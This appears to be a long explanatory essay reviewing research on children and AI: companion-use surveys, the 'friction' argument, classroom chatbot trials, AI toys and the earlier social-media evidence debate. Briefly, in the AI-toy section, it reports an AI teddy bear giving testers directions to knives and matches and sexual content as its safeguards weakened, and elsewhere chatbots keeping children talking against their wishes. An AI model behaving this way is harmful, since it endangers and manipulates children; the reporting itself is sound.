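A fourteen-year-old who tells ChatGPT every night about rows with her sister could count as a daily companion user in the American survey, but she wouldn't count as a companion user at all in the Australian one. A boy who opened Character.AI once to talk to a cartoon character would count as a companion user in both.

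Antipov (2026), in *Алгоритм выслушает, но не спасёт*, reports that Gallup, working with the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital, surveyed 15,925 people between May and August 2026. Gault describes the 33% both as young people who had an AI companion and as those who used AI as one, while Antipov describes them as using AI for friendly conversation. These descriptions differ, because somebody who chats to Gemini about football has had a friendly conversation but probably wouldn't say she has an AI companion. The participants were also aged 15 to 22, so many were adults.

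A newer American survey, Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), avoided the word "companion" and asked children how often they used AI for various purposes, including discussing their feelings.

| Survey | Who took part | What counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robb and Mann, April to May 2025 | 1,060 Americans aged 13 to 17 | Any AI that the teenager considered a companion | 72% ever, 52% at least a few times a month |
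| Herbert and colleagues, February to March 2026 | 1,950 Australians aged 10 to 17 | An app marketed as a companion | 8% ever, 4% in the past four weeks |
| Gallup, reported by Gault, May to August 2026 | 15,925 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries | Using AI as a companion | 33% |
| Common Sense Media, March 2026 | 1,204 Americans aged 9 to 17 | Discussing feelings or personal problems with AI | 37% of AI users, or about 32% of all children |

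### Why the figures are so far apart

Age explains very little. Among Australians aged 13 to 17, the same ages as the Americans, the figure rises only from 8% to 10%.

Sampling probably doesn't explain much either. About two-thirds of the American teenagers came from a panel of randomly chosen households, though only about 10% of those approached took part, and the rest were volunteers from an online panel. All the Australian children came from an online panel that recruited them through their parents. Children may not want to admit to using a companion app on a laptop their parent has just handed them, and only 43% of the parents of companion users knew about it. But even if half of the Australian teenagers who used these apps hid it, the true figure would be about 20%, still far below 72%.

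There is also good reason to think the 72% is too high. In Common Sense Media's 2026 survey, about 73% of 13- to 17-year-olds had ever used an AI chatbot. If 72% had used a companion a year earlier, almost every teenager who had used a chatbot had used it as a companion. It is much more likely that some of them counted ordinary use of ChatGPT as companion use. Robb and Mann accept that teenagers may have done this despite the definition. Common Sense Media's press release, *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions* (2025), still led with the number and described companion use as mainstream.

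Other answers in the same survey suggest a lower figure. Only 33% of the teenagers said they used companions for any kind of social interaction or relationship, such as practising conversation, getting emotional support or role-playing. Just 9% used one as a friend or best friend, and 8% for romantic or flirtatious conversation. The most common answer, at 46%, was that they saw companions as a tool or program.

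The Australian figure, by contrast, rises when it is based on how children use AI. Among children who had used any assistant or companion, 54% had used it for something personal or social, such as advice about their health, chatting about their feelings or "hanging out". That is about 43% of all the children surveyed, compared with 8% who had used an app marketed as a companion. Only 45% of those who had used a companion app said they had used it for any of these purposes. Herbert and colleagues suggest that some were reluctant to say so, or that the survey missed some uses. Some may also have tried an app only once, out of curiosity.

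The gap between the two countries shrank from ninefold to about twofold when their surveys used nearly the same question. About 17% of all the Australian children surveyed had talked to AI about their feelings or challenges, compared with about 32% of the American children. The remaining difference could be real, or it could come from the question format. The Americans were asked how often they did this and the Australians whether they ever had, and asking "how often" makes it easier to say yes.

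Several of these figures are about a third. Crossmap News' *Global study finds a third of young people have an AI companion* (2026) reports another, from a survey in 11 countries by Young Life, a Christian youth organisation. These figures cover different groups and behaviours, so they don't confirm one another. One is the share of American teenagers who use companions socially, another is the share of young people up to 22 who use AI as a companion, and another is the share of American children as young as nine who have discussed a personal problem with AI, perhaps once.

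### Which figure answers which question

A government considering an age limit for apps sold as companions should start from the Australian 8%, because that is roughly the group the limit would affect. 2% of the children had used a companion whose terms of use restrict it to adults, so a limit in the terms does not keep every child out.

The 43% figure is the better one for deciding whether ChatGPT and similar assistants need safeguards for personal conversations with children. Most of these conversations happen in assistants, so a rule that applied only to apps marketed as companions would miss them. State lawmakers in America have had to choose whether to define companions by how they are marketed or by how they are used. Among children who had talked to ChatGPT about personal things, only 9% did so from the start, while 35% did so after using it "lots of times". Children can therefore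 come to confide in a tool they first used for homework, without downloading anything new.

The much smaller share of children who would go to a chatbot first for help would be more useful to a school deciding how many counsellors it needs. When American children were asked whom they would turn to first about their feelings or a personal problem, 5% chose an AI chatbot, 56% a trusted adult and 32% a friend. Among children who often felt lonely, 14% chose the chatbot.

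These figures do not yet show a trend. Comparing the 72% from 2025 with the 8% from 2026 suggests that companion use has fallen sharply, but comparing the 8% with Gallup's 33% suggests that it has risen sharply. Common Sense Media plans to repeat its 2026 survey with new groups of children, which should show whether use is rising.

### Loneliness among young users

Young people who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness in Gallup's survey. Common Sense Media found that 54% of children who used AI daily felt lonely at least some of the time, against 33% of those who used it less than once a month or never. Daily users also rated their happiness slightly lower on average, at 7.9 out of 10 against 8.5 for children who never used AI. Common Sense Media's figures are American and cover every kind of AI, including homework help and the summaries in Google's search results, so they are weak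 evidence about companions in particular.

Older children use AI more, and they may be lonelier for unrelated reasons. Suppose that half of teenagers and 30% of 9- to 12-year-olds felt lonely, however much AI they used. By a rough calculation from the survey's age groups, the share who felt lonely would still be about 5 points higher among daily users than among children who rarely or never used AI. That would explain about a quarter of the 21-point gap.

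The rest of the link could arise because lonely children turn to AI, because AI use makes children lonelier, or because something else, such as a change of school, causes both. Common Sense Media and Gallup both warn that their surveys can't separate these explanations. Among adults, the French trial and Folk and Dunn's surveys together gave evidence for both directions.

The Australian survey contains good evidence of self-selection. Among gay, bisexual and other sexually diverse teenagers, 27% had used companion apps, compared with 8% of straight teenagers. The first group included only 96 teenagers, so the 27% is imprecise, but the gap is large. An app presumably doesn't change a teenager's sexuality, so the difference must come mainly from who seeks these apps out, or who is willing to admit using them. Children with a diagnosed mental health condition were also more likely to have used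 one (17%, against 7% of children without a disability or diagnosis). Both groups may have been lonelier than average before they used the apps.

### The argument from friction

Loneliness may not be the most important outcome for teenagers who use AI companions, because they could feel content and still fail to learn how to get on with people. Thao Ha, a psychologist at Arizona State University, and four co-authors, two of them high school students, made this case in *The Lancet Child & Adolescent Health* in June 2026. Their article is a commentary, not a new experiment, although the university's summary is headlined *AI companionship poses risks for teen development, study shows*.

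The argument starts from the claim that people learn in adolescence to control their emotions, settle conflicts, see another person's point of view and set boundaries, mostly through emotionally charged dealings with friends, partners and family. A chatbot replies at once, doesn't judge and usually takes the user's side, so it offers the comfort of talking to someone without the difficulty.

Ha and her colleagues think this could do harm in two ways. They call one "relational displacement", in which teenagers talk to AI instead of having a hard conversation with a person. Suppose a fifteen-year-old finds out that his best friend has passed on a secret. Without a chatbot, he might sulk for two days and then confront her. He would hear her side, perhaps learn that she thought everyone already knew, and find that a friendship can survive a row. With a chatbot, he describes what happened, reads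 that his anger is understandable, feels better and never raises it with her, so neither of them practises resolving a conflict. Missing that practice once hardly matters, but missing it in most quarrels between 13 and 18 might, because the researchers believe these skills help protect people from depression, anxiety and loneliness.

The other harm is "maladaptive relational learning", or learning false expectations of other people. A girl used to instant, approving replies may take a boyfriend's slow or critical reply as rejection. The paper warns that such expectations could make teenagers more vulnerable to rejection, dating violence and mental health problems.

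In Australia, 62% of children who had used AI said it had at least sometimes made them feel reassured or proved right, and 8% said it had tried to keep them talking when they wanted to stop. In America, a third of teenagers who had used AI companions said they had at least once chosen to discuss something important with one instead of a person.

On the other hand, 80% of those American users spent more time with friends than with AI companions, and only 6% spent less. Two-thirds of all the teenagers found conversations with companions less satisfying than those with friends. This is reassuring about whether companions displace friends in general, but it doesn't really address the concern of Ha and her colleagues. The conversations they worry about may take up only ten minutes a week, so a teenager could spend every afternoon with friends and still take each quarrel to a chatbot.

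### Rehearsal and support

Teenagers can use AI to rehearse, which is the most direct reply to the friction argument. Among the American teenagers who had used companions, 39% said they had practised social skills with them that they then used in real life. The most common skill was starting a conversation (18%), while 11% mentioned apologising or resolving a conflict, which is much closer to what that argument is about. These are teenagers' own impressions, and some would have apologised anyway. But in the experiment that Elizabeth Dunn described, people who used AI to prepare for a difficult conversation were more likely to go through with it.

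A lot depends on whether the chatbot comes before the difficult conversation or replaces it. The fifteen-year-old with the leaked secret could ask for help working out what to say to his friend, and then say it. This depends partly on design, and Ha and her colleagues accept that AI could encourage teenagers to reflect and then send them back to other people. It is less clear whether users can practise being disagreed with, because they can always tell the chatbot to stop or close the app.

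AI may also help teenagers who have nobody suitable to talk to. The commentary's examples are those who live in rural areas, are disabled or LGBTQIA+, or can't easily see a counsellor. A gay teenager in a small town may have no one to confide in, so a chatbot wouldn't be displacing other conversations. These teenagers are a minority. In Gallup's survey, 93% of young people had a close friend they saw in person, and only 4% had close online relationships but no such friend, according to Век's *Исследование* (2026). A rule designed around the average teenager could still do real harm to that minority.

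The same groups also report more bad experiences. Among Australian teenagers who had used AI, 31% of those who were sexually diverse had received a potentially harmful or inappropriate response, compared with 16% of those who were straight. Children with a disability were more likely than others to say AI had made them feel liked, valued or accepted (51% against 44%), and also more likely to say it had made them feel something negative (54% against 45%). AI also does not reliably direct children to other help. Of the American children who had discussed their feelings with AI, 61% had never had a chatbot tell them where to get mental health support.

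The friction argument's main weakness is that it is a prediction about adulthood, but these surveys each questioned children only once. ChatGPT is four years old, so the first children to grow up with it are still growing up. Ha and her colleagues ask for research on how AI affects development over time, and for more relationship education and counselling in the meantime. They don't call for teenagers to stop using AI.

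### What a cohort study would have to measure

A cohort study follows the same people for years, but Common Sense Media's repeated surveys will each question new children. Ha is recruiting 300 adolescents and their romantic partners for an 18-month study that will collect data from their phones. It should be good at showing what happens after a couple argue and one of them opens a chatbot. But it leaves out teenagers who have no partner, who may be the most likely to turn to AI instead.

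A study testing the friction argument would have to begin before children start using AI. In Australia, 64% of 10- to 12-year-olds had already used an AI assistant, so researchers should probably recruit children at eight or nine and record their friendships, mental health and family circumstances then. Otherwise they couldn't tell whether a child became withdrawn after using AI or was withdrawn already.

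Studies would need to record what children use AI for as well as which app they open, because the brand is a poor guide to the purpose. Phone records would be more reliable than memory for measuring the amount of use. Children could label a sample of their conversations as homework, advice or company, so researchers would not have to read them all.

Relationship skills are harder to measure than loneliness, and asking teenagers in a questionnaire whether they are good at resolving conflicts isn't enough. Researchers could film pairs of friends discussing a real disagreement, then have raters who don't know which teenagers use AI score how well each one listens and compromises. They could also ask friends and teachers about these skills and check whether friendships last. Researchers would also need to measure loneliness and social isolation separately, as with adults. Repeating these measurements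 every few months would help show whether AI use or the difficulties came first.

The study would also have to be large. By a rough calculation, if one teenager in ten is a heavy user, researchers would need about 2,200 teenagers to detect a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between heavy users and everyone else, and nearly 9,000 to detect a difference of 0.1. If a third of the teenagers dropped out, researchers would have to start with about 3,300 and 13,000 respectively.

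Even then, children would be choosing how much they use companions. Researchers could reduce this problem by offering a randomly chosen half of the families free software that blocks personal conversations with chatbots, then comparing all families by the group they were assigned to. This trial would be easier to justify than giving companions to children who don't have them, and it would test something parents and governments can do.

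## A school trial in Turkey: better practice, worse exam results

Critics of AI companions worry that teenagers will miss the practice they get from difficult conversations. Researchers have tested a similar worry in mathematics lessons, where an exam can measure what pupils learned from practice. In autumn 2023, a team led from the University of Pennsylvania gave some pupils at a Turkish high school a chatbot to practise with, then took it away for the exam. Pupils with a plain chatbot scored 48% higher in practice than pupils without one, but 17% lower in the exam, according to *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024; published in *PNAS* in 2025).

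When pupils use AI for homework, their marks measure what they can produce with the tool, not what they have learned and can still do without it. A school that looked only at homework would therefore have judged the plain chatbot a success.

### How the trial worked

*Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, an earlier version of the paper, describes the trial, which covered nearly a thousand pupils in about fifty classes. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher went over a topic, then pupils worked through practice problems and sat a closed-book exam. Each exam problem closely resembled one they had just practised.

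The researchers randomly assigned each class to one of three kinds of practice. One group had only textbooks and notes. Another had a chatbot much like ChatGPT, running on GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. The third had a version of the same chatbot that gave hints and was instructed never to reveal the full solution.

| Practice with | Practice score (out of 100) | Exam score without AI (out of 100) |
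|---|---|---|
| Books and notes | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| Plain chatbot | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| Hint-giving chatbot | 64.5 | 31.7 |

The plain chatbot group scored 5.4 points below a low average of 32.1, which is a 17% loss, or about a fifth of a standard deviation. Because the researchers assigned whole classes, the estimate is less precise than a sample of a thousand pupils would suggest. By a rough calculation, the true loss could be between 1 and 10 points. The exam came straight after practice, so it can't show whether the gap lasted until the end of term.

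Pupils in the plain chatbot group didn't think they had learned less. Those with the hint version thought they had done better in the exam, although they hadn't. As in the French trial, people misjudged the effect.

### Copying, and what the hints changed

The plain chatbot was often wrong, which could have taught pupils wrong methods, but its mistakes didn't seem to carry over into the exam. When the researchers asked it for the answer to each of the 57 practice problems ten times, it was right only 51% of the time. Pupils did worse on the practice problems where it tended to get the reasoning wrong, but not significantly worse on the matching exam problems.

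Bastani and colleagues think pupils were copying. Pupils know arithmetic fairly well, so if they had been following the chatbot's working, they should have caught its calculation slips more easily than its faulty reasoning. But both kinds of error lowered practice scores by about the same amount. The messages also suggest copying, since the plain chatbot group most often just asked for the answer. Practice marks counted towards final grades, so pupils benefited from copying immediately and the harm only appeared later, in the exam.

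Teachers had supplied the hint version, unlike the other one, with the correct solution to each problem and a list of common mistakes, so it rarely misled pupils. It was also instructed to make pupils show their own work first. If a pupil was stuck on finding the equation of a parallel line, its first reply would be a question about what she knew of the slopes of parallel lines. Pupils sent it more messages, and over the four sessions they increasingly tried the problems themselves.

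The trial can't separate the two changes, though the evidence that errors didn't carry over suggests that withholding the answer mattered more. The hints removed most of the harm, but pupils who had more than doubled their practice scores did no better in the exam than those with a textbook. Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Making AI Tutoring Productive* that pupils may have lost interest once they realised the chatbot wouldn't hand over answers, but the message logs don't fit this well. Pupils may instead have had little practice at starting problems themselves, because the chatbot supplied each next step.

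Withholding answers isn't always best, either. In a November 2026 research review for Stanford University, Walker, Fesler and colleagues describe a trial of 199 American college students. Those who got the answer and an explanation immediately scored higher afterwards than those who got encouragement and hints first. The students were paid volunteers, so they may have had more reason to read the explanation than students doing homework for a mark.

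### Does a 2023 result still apply?

A current model would get nearly all of the Turkish problems right, so practice scores would probably rise further. But greater accuracy might not protect students' learning, because wrong answers don't seem to have caused the harm. Students are also more tempted to copy from a chatbot that is always right than from one that is wrong half the time.

Better models may also be better teachers. In the summer of 2026, *StudentBench* (2026) compared AI tutors, human tutors and no tutoring for people preparing for the GRE, an American entrance test for graduate school. Learning gains from the AI tutors, which had fairly little guidance, were equivalent to those from human tutors, meaning within 0.25 standard deviations. That margin is larger than the whole loss in the Turkish exam, so a modest difference could remain.

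College students can also learn more with an ordinary chatbot. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. A randomly chosen half could use AI. In a test without AI immediately afterwards, that half scored 7.2 percentage points higher (0.28 SD). A week later they were still 3.9 points ahead, though this narrowly missed statistical significance. Cheating may explain about a fifth of the first gain, the researchers estimate, because students in the AI group broke the rules of the first test more often, while nobody broke the rules of the second.

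Most of the students who used AI asked it to explain things. A few had it do the work for them, and their essays were 1.5 SD better than those of students without AI. A week later, writing without AI, they had no advantage. That matches the Turkish pattern, but only 9% of the AI users, perhaps six or seven people, worked this way, and they chose to rather than being assigned to.

### Saving time on the part that teaches

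Contractor and Reyes gave both groups the same amount of time, but outside a laboratory many students use AI to finish sooner. Walker and colleagues describe a Brazilian trial in which business students prepared a presentation with or without ChatGPT. The ChatGPT group reported spending 3.2 hours on it, and the others reported 5.8. On a surprise test 45 days later, the students who had worked without ChatGPT scored higher. Their extra 2.6 hours of work may explain much of the difference. Some students might accept learning less to save time, but a school that sets the work for its educational value should not.

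The largest study of this habit is *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian and colleagues, 2026), which uses ten years of records from ALEKS, an online mathematics program. Students can paste a word problem into a chatbot in seconds, but a problem that requires plotting points on an interactive graph is much harder to hand over. The researchers compared how long students spent on each kind before and after ChatGPT's release. Over eleven quarters, time on word problems fell by 31.3% among high-school pupils, 26.9% among college students and 9.0% among middle-school pupils. It didn't detectably change among Grade 5 pupils, who are about ten.

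On later questions that students answered under supervision, the odds of a correct answer to a word problem fell by about 25% relative to graph problems. If students had been getting 80% right, that would be a drop to 75%. A general decline in reading could also make word problems harder, and the students weren't assigned to use AI. But weaker readers should take longer over word problems, and these students got faster, mainly when unsupervised.

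### Tutoring programmes that raised scores

The most encouraging recent trial took place in Sierra Leone. Google and a partner, Fab AI, enrolled 1,763 junior secondary pupils from 48 mathematics classes and reported the results in *Teaching with Gemini* (2026). For eight weeks, teachers in the AI group used Guided Learning, a teaching feature of Google's Gemini chatbot, in half of their weekly lessons. Pupils worked in pairs towards goals the teacher set, then discussed the work as a class. Their mathematics scores ended 0.258 standard deviations higher than those of pupils taught as usual, enough to move an average pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 60th.

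Google was testing its own product. By a rough calculation, the true effect could be anywhere from 0.03 to 0.49 SD. Pupils got new lesson plans and pair work along with the AI, so the trial measures the effect of the whole package. That is the right comparison for an education ministry deciding whether to buy it all, but it is less useful for one that already has good lesson plans. Walker and colleagues also report that pupils who were already stronger at mathematics gained more.

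Some programmes keep a human tutor involved. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) describes a trial in five British schools, where expert tutors checked each message from Google's teaching model before it reached the 165 pupils. These pupils did at least as well as those who chatted to human tutors alone, and better on topics they hadn't yet met. In an American trial, software called Tutor CoPilot suggested replies to 900 tutors, and their pupils mastered more topics. Pupils of the least experienced tutors gained most. According to Oreopoulos and colleagues, the suggestions led tutors to ask more guiding questions and give away fewer answers.

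Giving teachers a general chatbot has worked less well. Walker and colleagues describe a one-semester Turkish trial with 193 teachers and 2,816 pupils. The teachers mostly used the chatbot to produce materials and barely revised them, which may be much like pupils copying answers. Average exam scores didn't change, but scores fell among pupils of the weaker teachers. Pupils also became less motivated and less confident, even though nobody had told them about the AI.

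Oreopoulos and colleagues compared their AI tutor with the same practice website without AI. More than 6,000 middle-school pupils around Chattanooga, Tennessee, took part in March 2026. With the AI tutor, pupils recovered better from mistakes but got through fewer questions. A week later, there was no overall gain. The one hopeful sign was an only marginally significant difference of about three percentage points on one kind of problem, among pupils who had to get three answers in a row right before moving on. That rule may help because a pupil who gets one answer from the tutor still has to solve the next problem.

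In these trials, AI tends to raise unaided scores when it adds teaching or planning that pupils would otherwise lack, as in Sierra Leone. It adds little to software that already gives good practice, and does harm when it lets pupils skip practice. Contractor and Reyes calculate an average gain of 0.19 SD across 14 experiments, but a school can't assume it will gain as much.

### Do the effects last beyond a term?

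Walker and colleagues found 52 studies strong enough to establish cause, up from 20 in their March review. They conclude that the evidence doesn't yet show whether AI can produce long-term gains. Most of the follow-up tests came within a week.

*Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Chung, Zhang and colleagues) reports the longest trial of a modern AI tutor. Hamsa and Osbert Bastani worked on both this trial and the first Turkish one. For five months in 2025, high-school students in Taipei took a Python course with an AI tutor that avoided giving answers. For a random half, software also chose the difficulty of each practice problem, partly by estimating the student's understanding from their conversations with the tutor. The other half worked through a fixed sequence from easy to hard. In a written exam without AI, the students whose problems the software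 chose scored 0.15 SD higher.

Both groups had the tutor, so this result shows the effect of choosing problems well, not whether the tutor itself helped. The results cover 770 of the 1,047 students who joined. The rest dropped out, were suspected of cheating or were excluded for other reasons. According to The Hechinger Report, the students were volunteers, many of them highly motivated, and those new to Python gained more than those with experience.

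Walker and colleagues include one longer trial of older software, in which about 19,000 Brazilian pupils received either automated feedback on their essays or none for a whole school year. The feedback improved writing scores, and adding human graders didn't improve them further. The program marked essays but couldn't write them, so pupils couldn't use it as a substitute for their own work.

A ministry can learn more at little cost by running its own pilots. It could introduce a tool in half of its schools, chosen by lottery, and a year later compare the two groups' results in the ordinary exams, which pupils sit without AI.

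### The same problem in a first job

At school, an exam eventually reveals the gap between performance and learning, but most employers never test for it. Suppose two trainee accountants start on the same day, and one uses AI to finish twelve tax returns a week while the other does eight by hand. The first will look better in the firm's records, which don't measure whether either trainee would notice that a client's figures make no sense.

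The evidence on workers is mixed. Contractor and Reyes summarise several experiments in which people used AI and were later tested without it. Software developers who used it while learning an unfamiliar programming library scored substantially worse on an unaided test. Senior patent lawyers drafted better unaided after working with an AI drafting tool, but junior ones did not. Customer-support staff seem to have learned from AI suggestions, and adults with less education kept some of their gains.

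The lawyers' result matters most for the argument about entry-level hiring. If experienced people learn from AI's drafts because they can already tell a good draft from a bad one, AI could widen the gap between juniors and seniors even at firms that keep hiring juniors. However, this result comes from one experiment in one profession.

Unaided skill may matter less if a reliable AI is always available. Few people miss being able to do long division, and Bastani and colleagues themselves mention calculators and typing. This argument is weaker when people have to check the tool's work, since the Turkish pupils either couldn't spot the chatbot's mistakes or didn't bother. In 2013 the American aviation regulator advised airlines to have pilots fly by hand more often, because heavy use of autopilot was eroding the skill they would need if it failed. Employers could similarly give trainees some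 work each month to complete without AI.

### Preschoolers and talking machines

A ten-year-old who copies an answer at least knows there was a problem to solve. Children under five are still learning to talk, concentrate and play pretend, and they learn much of this by talking with adults.

Before ChatGPT, the education researcher Ying Xu and her colleagues tested whether a machine could take the adult's role in reading a story to a child. In *Same benefits, different communication patterns* (2021), 90 children aged three to six listened to a story from an adult or from a smart speaker that asked questions and responded to the answers. The speaker's questions helped children understand the story as much as the adult's did. Children said more to the adult, used more varied words and kept closer to the subject, but they pronounced their answers more clearly for the speaker, perhaps because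 they thought it might not understand them.

A second experiment, *Dialogue with a conversational agent promotes children's story comprehension via enhancing engagement* (2022), randomly assigned 117 children to a human or a machine reader, with or without questions. Questions improved story comprehension with both readers. This suggests that much of the benefit of reading together comes from the conversation, which a machine can partly supply. But with about 29 children in each condition, the experiment would usually have missed a difference between human and machine readers smaller than about 0.7 SD.

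The children spent a short time with a program whose questions researchers had written in advance, and the alternative was an adult giving them full attention. At home, a talking speaker could add to a child's day if the parent is busy cooking dinner, but it would replace something better if it took the place of a bedtime story.

Today's AI toys are far less predictable, because a language model generates their replies. *Trouble in Toyland* (2025), a report by the American consumer group PIRG, found that Kumma, a teddy bear made by FoloToy, told testers where they might find knives and matches and discussed sexual topics in detail. Its safeguards weakened as conversations grew longer. FoloToy temporarily withdrew the bear, and OpenAI cut off the company's access to the model it had used. The testers were adults trying to provoke bad answers, so the tests show what such a toy can say, but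 not how often a child would hear it.

For *AI in the Early Years* (2026), University of Cambridge researchers observed 14 young children playing with Gabbo, a soft toy with a chatbot inside. No one was trying to make the toy fail, but it coped badly with make-believe. When offered an imaginary present, it replied that it couldn't open it. When a three-year-old said they were sad, it misheard and continued in a cheerful tone. Observing 14 children can reveal such problems, but it can't show whether the toy affects how children develop.

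A talking toy could either help or hinder imaginative play. A child with an ordinary bear has to invent everything the bear says, so a bear that talks may leave the child less to imagine. Or it may give the child new ideas, as a playmate does. Neither Xu's experiments nor the Cambridge observations measured attention over time, or whether children pretend less after months with a talking toy. The evidence on language is a little better, but it comes from short sessions with older technology.

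Doctors are therefore giving advice based on little evidence. Contemporary Pediatrics' *Navigating the risks and benefits of AI use in children* (2026) describes a review by researchers at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia. They think AI could support vocabulary in children up to five, but they worry that children of this age can't tell it from a person, and they recommend that parents join in. That advice is easy to follow, and it fits Xu's finding that children say more to an adult. For ages six to eleven, the review's concerns are closer to those in the Turkish trial, including that children will be tempted to have AI do their homework.

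Giving talking toys to a random group of toddlers would be hard to justify after the safety tests. Researchers would do better to recruit families who already own one and pay a random half to put it away for several months. Small wearable recorders can already count how often a child and an adult take turns in conversation, and those counts would show whether the toy was adding to family talk or replacing it.

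## Social media and teenagers: what an earlier dispute taught about evidence

Researchers were arguing about whether social media harms teenagers' mental health long before anyone asked the same question about AI companions. They still disagree about how large the harm is and whether social media causes it. Despite this, Australia has required large platforms since December 2025 to stop under-16s from holding accounts. A year later, most under-16s still use social media. The dispute is useful for thinking about AI because the two sides often drew opposite conclusions from the same surveys, and because the law has so far produced little evidence about who was right.

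### Running every defensible analysis

In 2017 the psychologist Jean Twenge and her colleagues reported that, in large American surveys, teenagers who spent more time on screens had more symptoms of depression. Other teams found little or no link in similar data. Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski, psychologists at the University of Oxford, suspected that the results depended on choices researchers made after seeing the data.

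In 2019 they tested this with specification-curve analysis, which means running every defensible analysis of the same data. Orben explains the method in *Improving Transparency*, a chapter of her doctoral thesis. One of the American surveys has five questions about mental health and suicide. A researcher could use any one of them or average any combination, which gives 31 options. She could measure technology use by hours of television, hours on other devices, or the average of the two. She could adjust for ethnicity or not, and score the answers in two ways. Together these choices give 372 reasonable analyses (31 × 3 × 2 × 2). A researcher who expects to find harm could try a few and, in good faith, settle on the one that shows it most clearly.

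A British survey could be analysed in over 600 million ways, so Orben and Przybylski ran about 20,000 of them. The three surveys they studied covered 355,358 teenagers. In the typical analysis of each survey, teenagers who used more digital technology had slightly lower well-being, but technology use accounted for at most 0.4% of the variation. By a rough calculation, about 52% of heavier users would be in the unhappier half of all teenagers, compared with 48% of lighter users.

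Orben and Przybylski then created 500 artificial versions of each survey in which technology and well-being had no connection. None produced a typical link as strong as the real one, so the link is unlikely to be due to chance. But they judged the link probably too small to justify a change of policy.

To put the size of the link in context, the researchers applied the same method to other things in the surveys. Among the British teenagers, the link between wearing glasses and lower well-being was about 1.5 times as strong as the link with technology. In one American survey, the link with eating potatoes was nearly as strong as the link with technology use, and the link with being bullied was more than four times as strong. The potato result became famous, but these comparisons are between correlations, so they can't show whether technology does more or less harm than anything else on the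 list.

### What the average leaves out

The 0.4% figure summarises analyses that differ a good deal. For social media alone, the British figure was 0.9%. The link appeared mainly when teenagers rated their own well-being, and was close to zero when their parents rated it. This may be because unhappy teenagers give gloomier answers to every question, including how long they spend online, or because parents do not notice that their children are unhappy.

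The British link almost disappeared when researchers adjusted for family background and attitudes. But the adjustments included how close teenagers felt to their parents and whether they disliked school. If time on a phone weakens that closeness or makes teenagers dislike school, the adjustment removes some of the harm researchers are looking for. Adjusting the American payroll figures for education raises the same problem.

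Twenge and Jonathan Haidt, a social psychologist at New York University, argue that averages hide the harm to heavy users. Suppose one teenager in ten is a heavy user, heavy use lowers well-being by 0.2 SD, and lighter use has no effect. Social media would then account for about 0.4% of the variation in well-being. A government that saw only that figure might not realize that one teenager in ten was worse off.

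Haidt and Twenge also think girls suffer more than boys. If the whole link came from girls, 0.4% among all teenagers would mean about 1.6% among girls. In 2022 Twenge, Haidt and colleagues repeated the specification-curve analysis on the same surveys, looking at social media alone and at girls separately, and found much stronger links.

A stronger correlation among girls still doesn't show what causes it. Candice Odgers, a psychologist at the University of California, Irvine, made this objection in a 2024 review of Haidt's book *The Anxious Generation*. She argued that young people who already have mental health problems use the platforms more, or in different ways. Folk and Dunn found this kind of self-selection among adults who use chatbots for company.

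*The Case Against Social Media*, published later in Haidt's newsletter After Babel, makes a broader argument that includes testimony from parents, teachers and clinicians. Their testimony is good evidence that some children are struggling, and they may notice things that questionnaires miss. But a mother who watches her daughter withdraw at 13 can't know whether her daughter would have withdrawn without Instagram.

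### Paying people to leave Facebook

A randomised trial deals with self-selection. *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues, 2019) reports one run around the American midterm elections of 2018. The researchers asked 2,743 Facebook users how much money they would want to deactivate their accounts for four weeks. They randomly chose some of those willing to do it for about $100 or less, paid them to deactivate, and checked that they stayed off.

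People who left Facebook gained about an hour a day, and they spent more time watching television alone and seeing friends and family. Their well-being rose slightly, by 0.09 standard deviations. They also knew less about the news and held less polarised political views.

After four weeks off Facebook, many participants kept using it less. The payment they wanted for staying off it again had fallen by 14%, according to Chicago Policy Review's *Are We Better Off with Less Social Media?* Allcott and colleagues concluded that the usual ways of measuring a product's value may overstate what Facebook is worth to its users. The same caution applies when an AI company cites how often people return to its chatbot as evidence of its value.

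The participants were adults, so the trial provides little evidence about 14-year-olds. It also removed a small number of people from Facebook while nearly all their friends kept using it. The 2026 experiment that paid people to stop using AI has the same limitation.

### One pupil offline, or the whole school

Suppose a school has 1,000 pupils, whose loneliness averages 4.5 on a scale from 3 to 9. Everyone joins a new app. Lunchtimes go quiet because people are looking at their phones, friends make their plans in group chats, and average loneliness rises to 5.5. Researchers then pay 50 randomly chosen pupils to delete the app for a month. These pupils sleep better, which lowers their loneliness by 0.3 points, but they miss invitations, which raises it by 0.2. Lunchtimes stay quiet because the other 950 are still on their phones.

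The 50 pupils who deleted the app end the month with a loneliness score of 5.4, and everyone else ends at 5.5. The researchers correctly report that deleting the app reduces loneliness by 0.1 points, or about a twentieth of a standard deviation. The app's effect on the whole school was ten times that. If missing invitations had raised loneliness by 0.5 points instead of 0.2, the trial would have made the app look good for pupils.

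This example doesn't show that social media has harmed whole schools. The same mistake could also hide a benefit, for instance if an app keeps a chess club going and so helps members who have never opened it. In *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research*, Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2025) note that observational studies often find worrying links, while randomised trials find small, conflicting or no effects. Reviewers tend to trust the trials, but Bak-Coleman and colleagues object that social media are complex systems in which people affect one another, and a trial that treats each person separately can miss those effects.

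There is some evidence that users see the problem themselves. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2023), the economist Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues asked American college students how much they would need to be paid to leave TikTok for four weeks. The average was $59 if other students stayed on it. But students would pay $28 on average to have everyone at their university, including themselves, leave. A person can reasonably keep using an app they dislike if leaving alone would be worse.

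Testing for effects on a whole group requires a change that applies to the whole group. Researchers could assign some schools to the change and not others, or a country could change the rules for every child at once.

### Australia's minimum age of 16

Australia's law took effect on 10 December 2025. It requires platforms to take reasonable steps to prevent under-16s from having accounts. The regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, considers that it covers ten platforms, including Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube. Companies can be fined up to A$109.2 million, but children and parents face no penalty.

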